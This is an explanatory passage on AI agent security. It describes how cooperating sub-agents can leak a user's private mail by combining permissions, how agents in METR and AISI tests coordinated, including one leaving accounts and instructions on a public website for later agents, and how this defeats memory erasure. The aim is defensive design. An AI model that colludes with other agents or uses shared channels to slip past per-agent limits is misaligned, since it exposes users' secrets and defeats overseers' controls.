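Two sub-agents can leak Alice's mail when one reads it and the other posts it, even if neither exceeds its own permissions. Miller and Shapiro point out that a program with no permission to read a file can still learn its contents if another program passes on the text.

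An object-capability system can prevent this by giving the two sub-agents no references that connect them. A provenance system can prevent it by keeping the "private" label on the text as it passes between them. Conflux doesn't address cooperation between two people who are each authorized for an action, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call a separate policy question. These defences depend on knowing how the agents can communicate, because an unknown channel bypasses both the missing references and the labels.

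The Hugging Face breach suggests this is a practical concern. METR found that agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. A designer who tested one agent at a time would have underestimated what the group could do.

Agents can cooperate without running at the same time. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The website served as the memory that Lampson's first rule forbids. Erasing an agent's memory between runs doesn't prevent this if the agent can write somewhere that the next agent can read.

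It is safest to assume that agents able to communicate will act as one program with all their permissions combined. This is fairly easy to plan for with payments. If the bank allows only one payment per bill, two cooperating sub-agents still can't pay it twice. Secrets have no equivalent limit, because the owner of an email can't count its copies. Once one agent has read the email, protecting it means controlling every channel out of the group.
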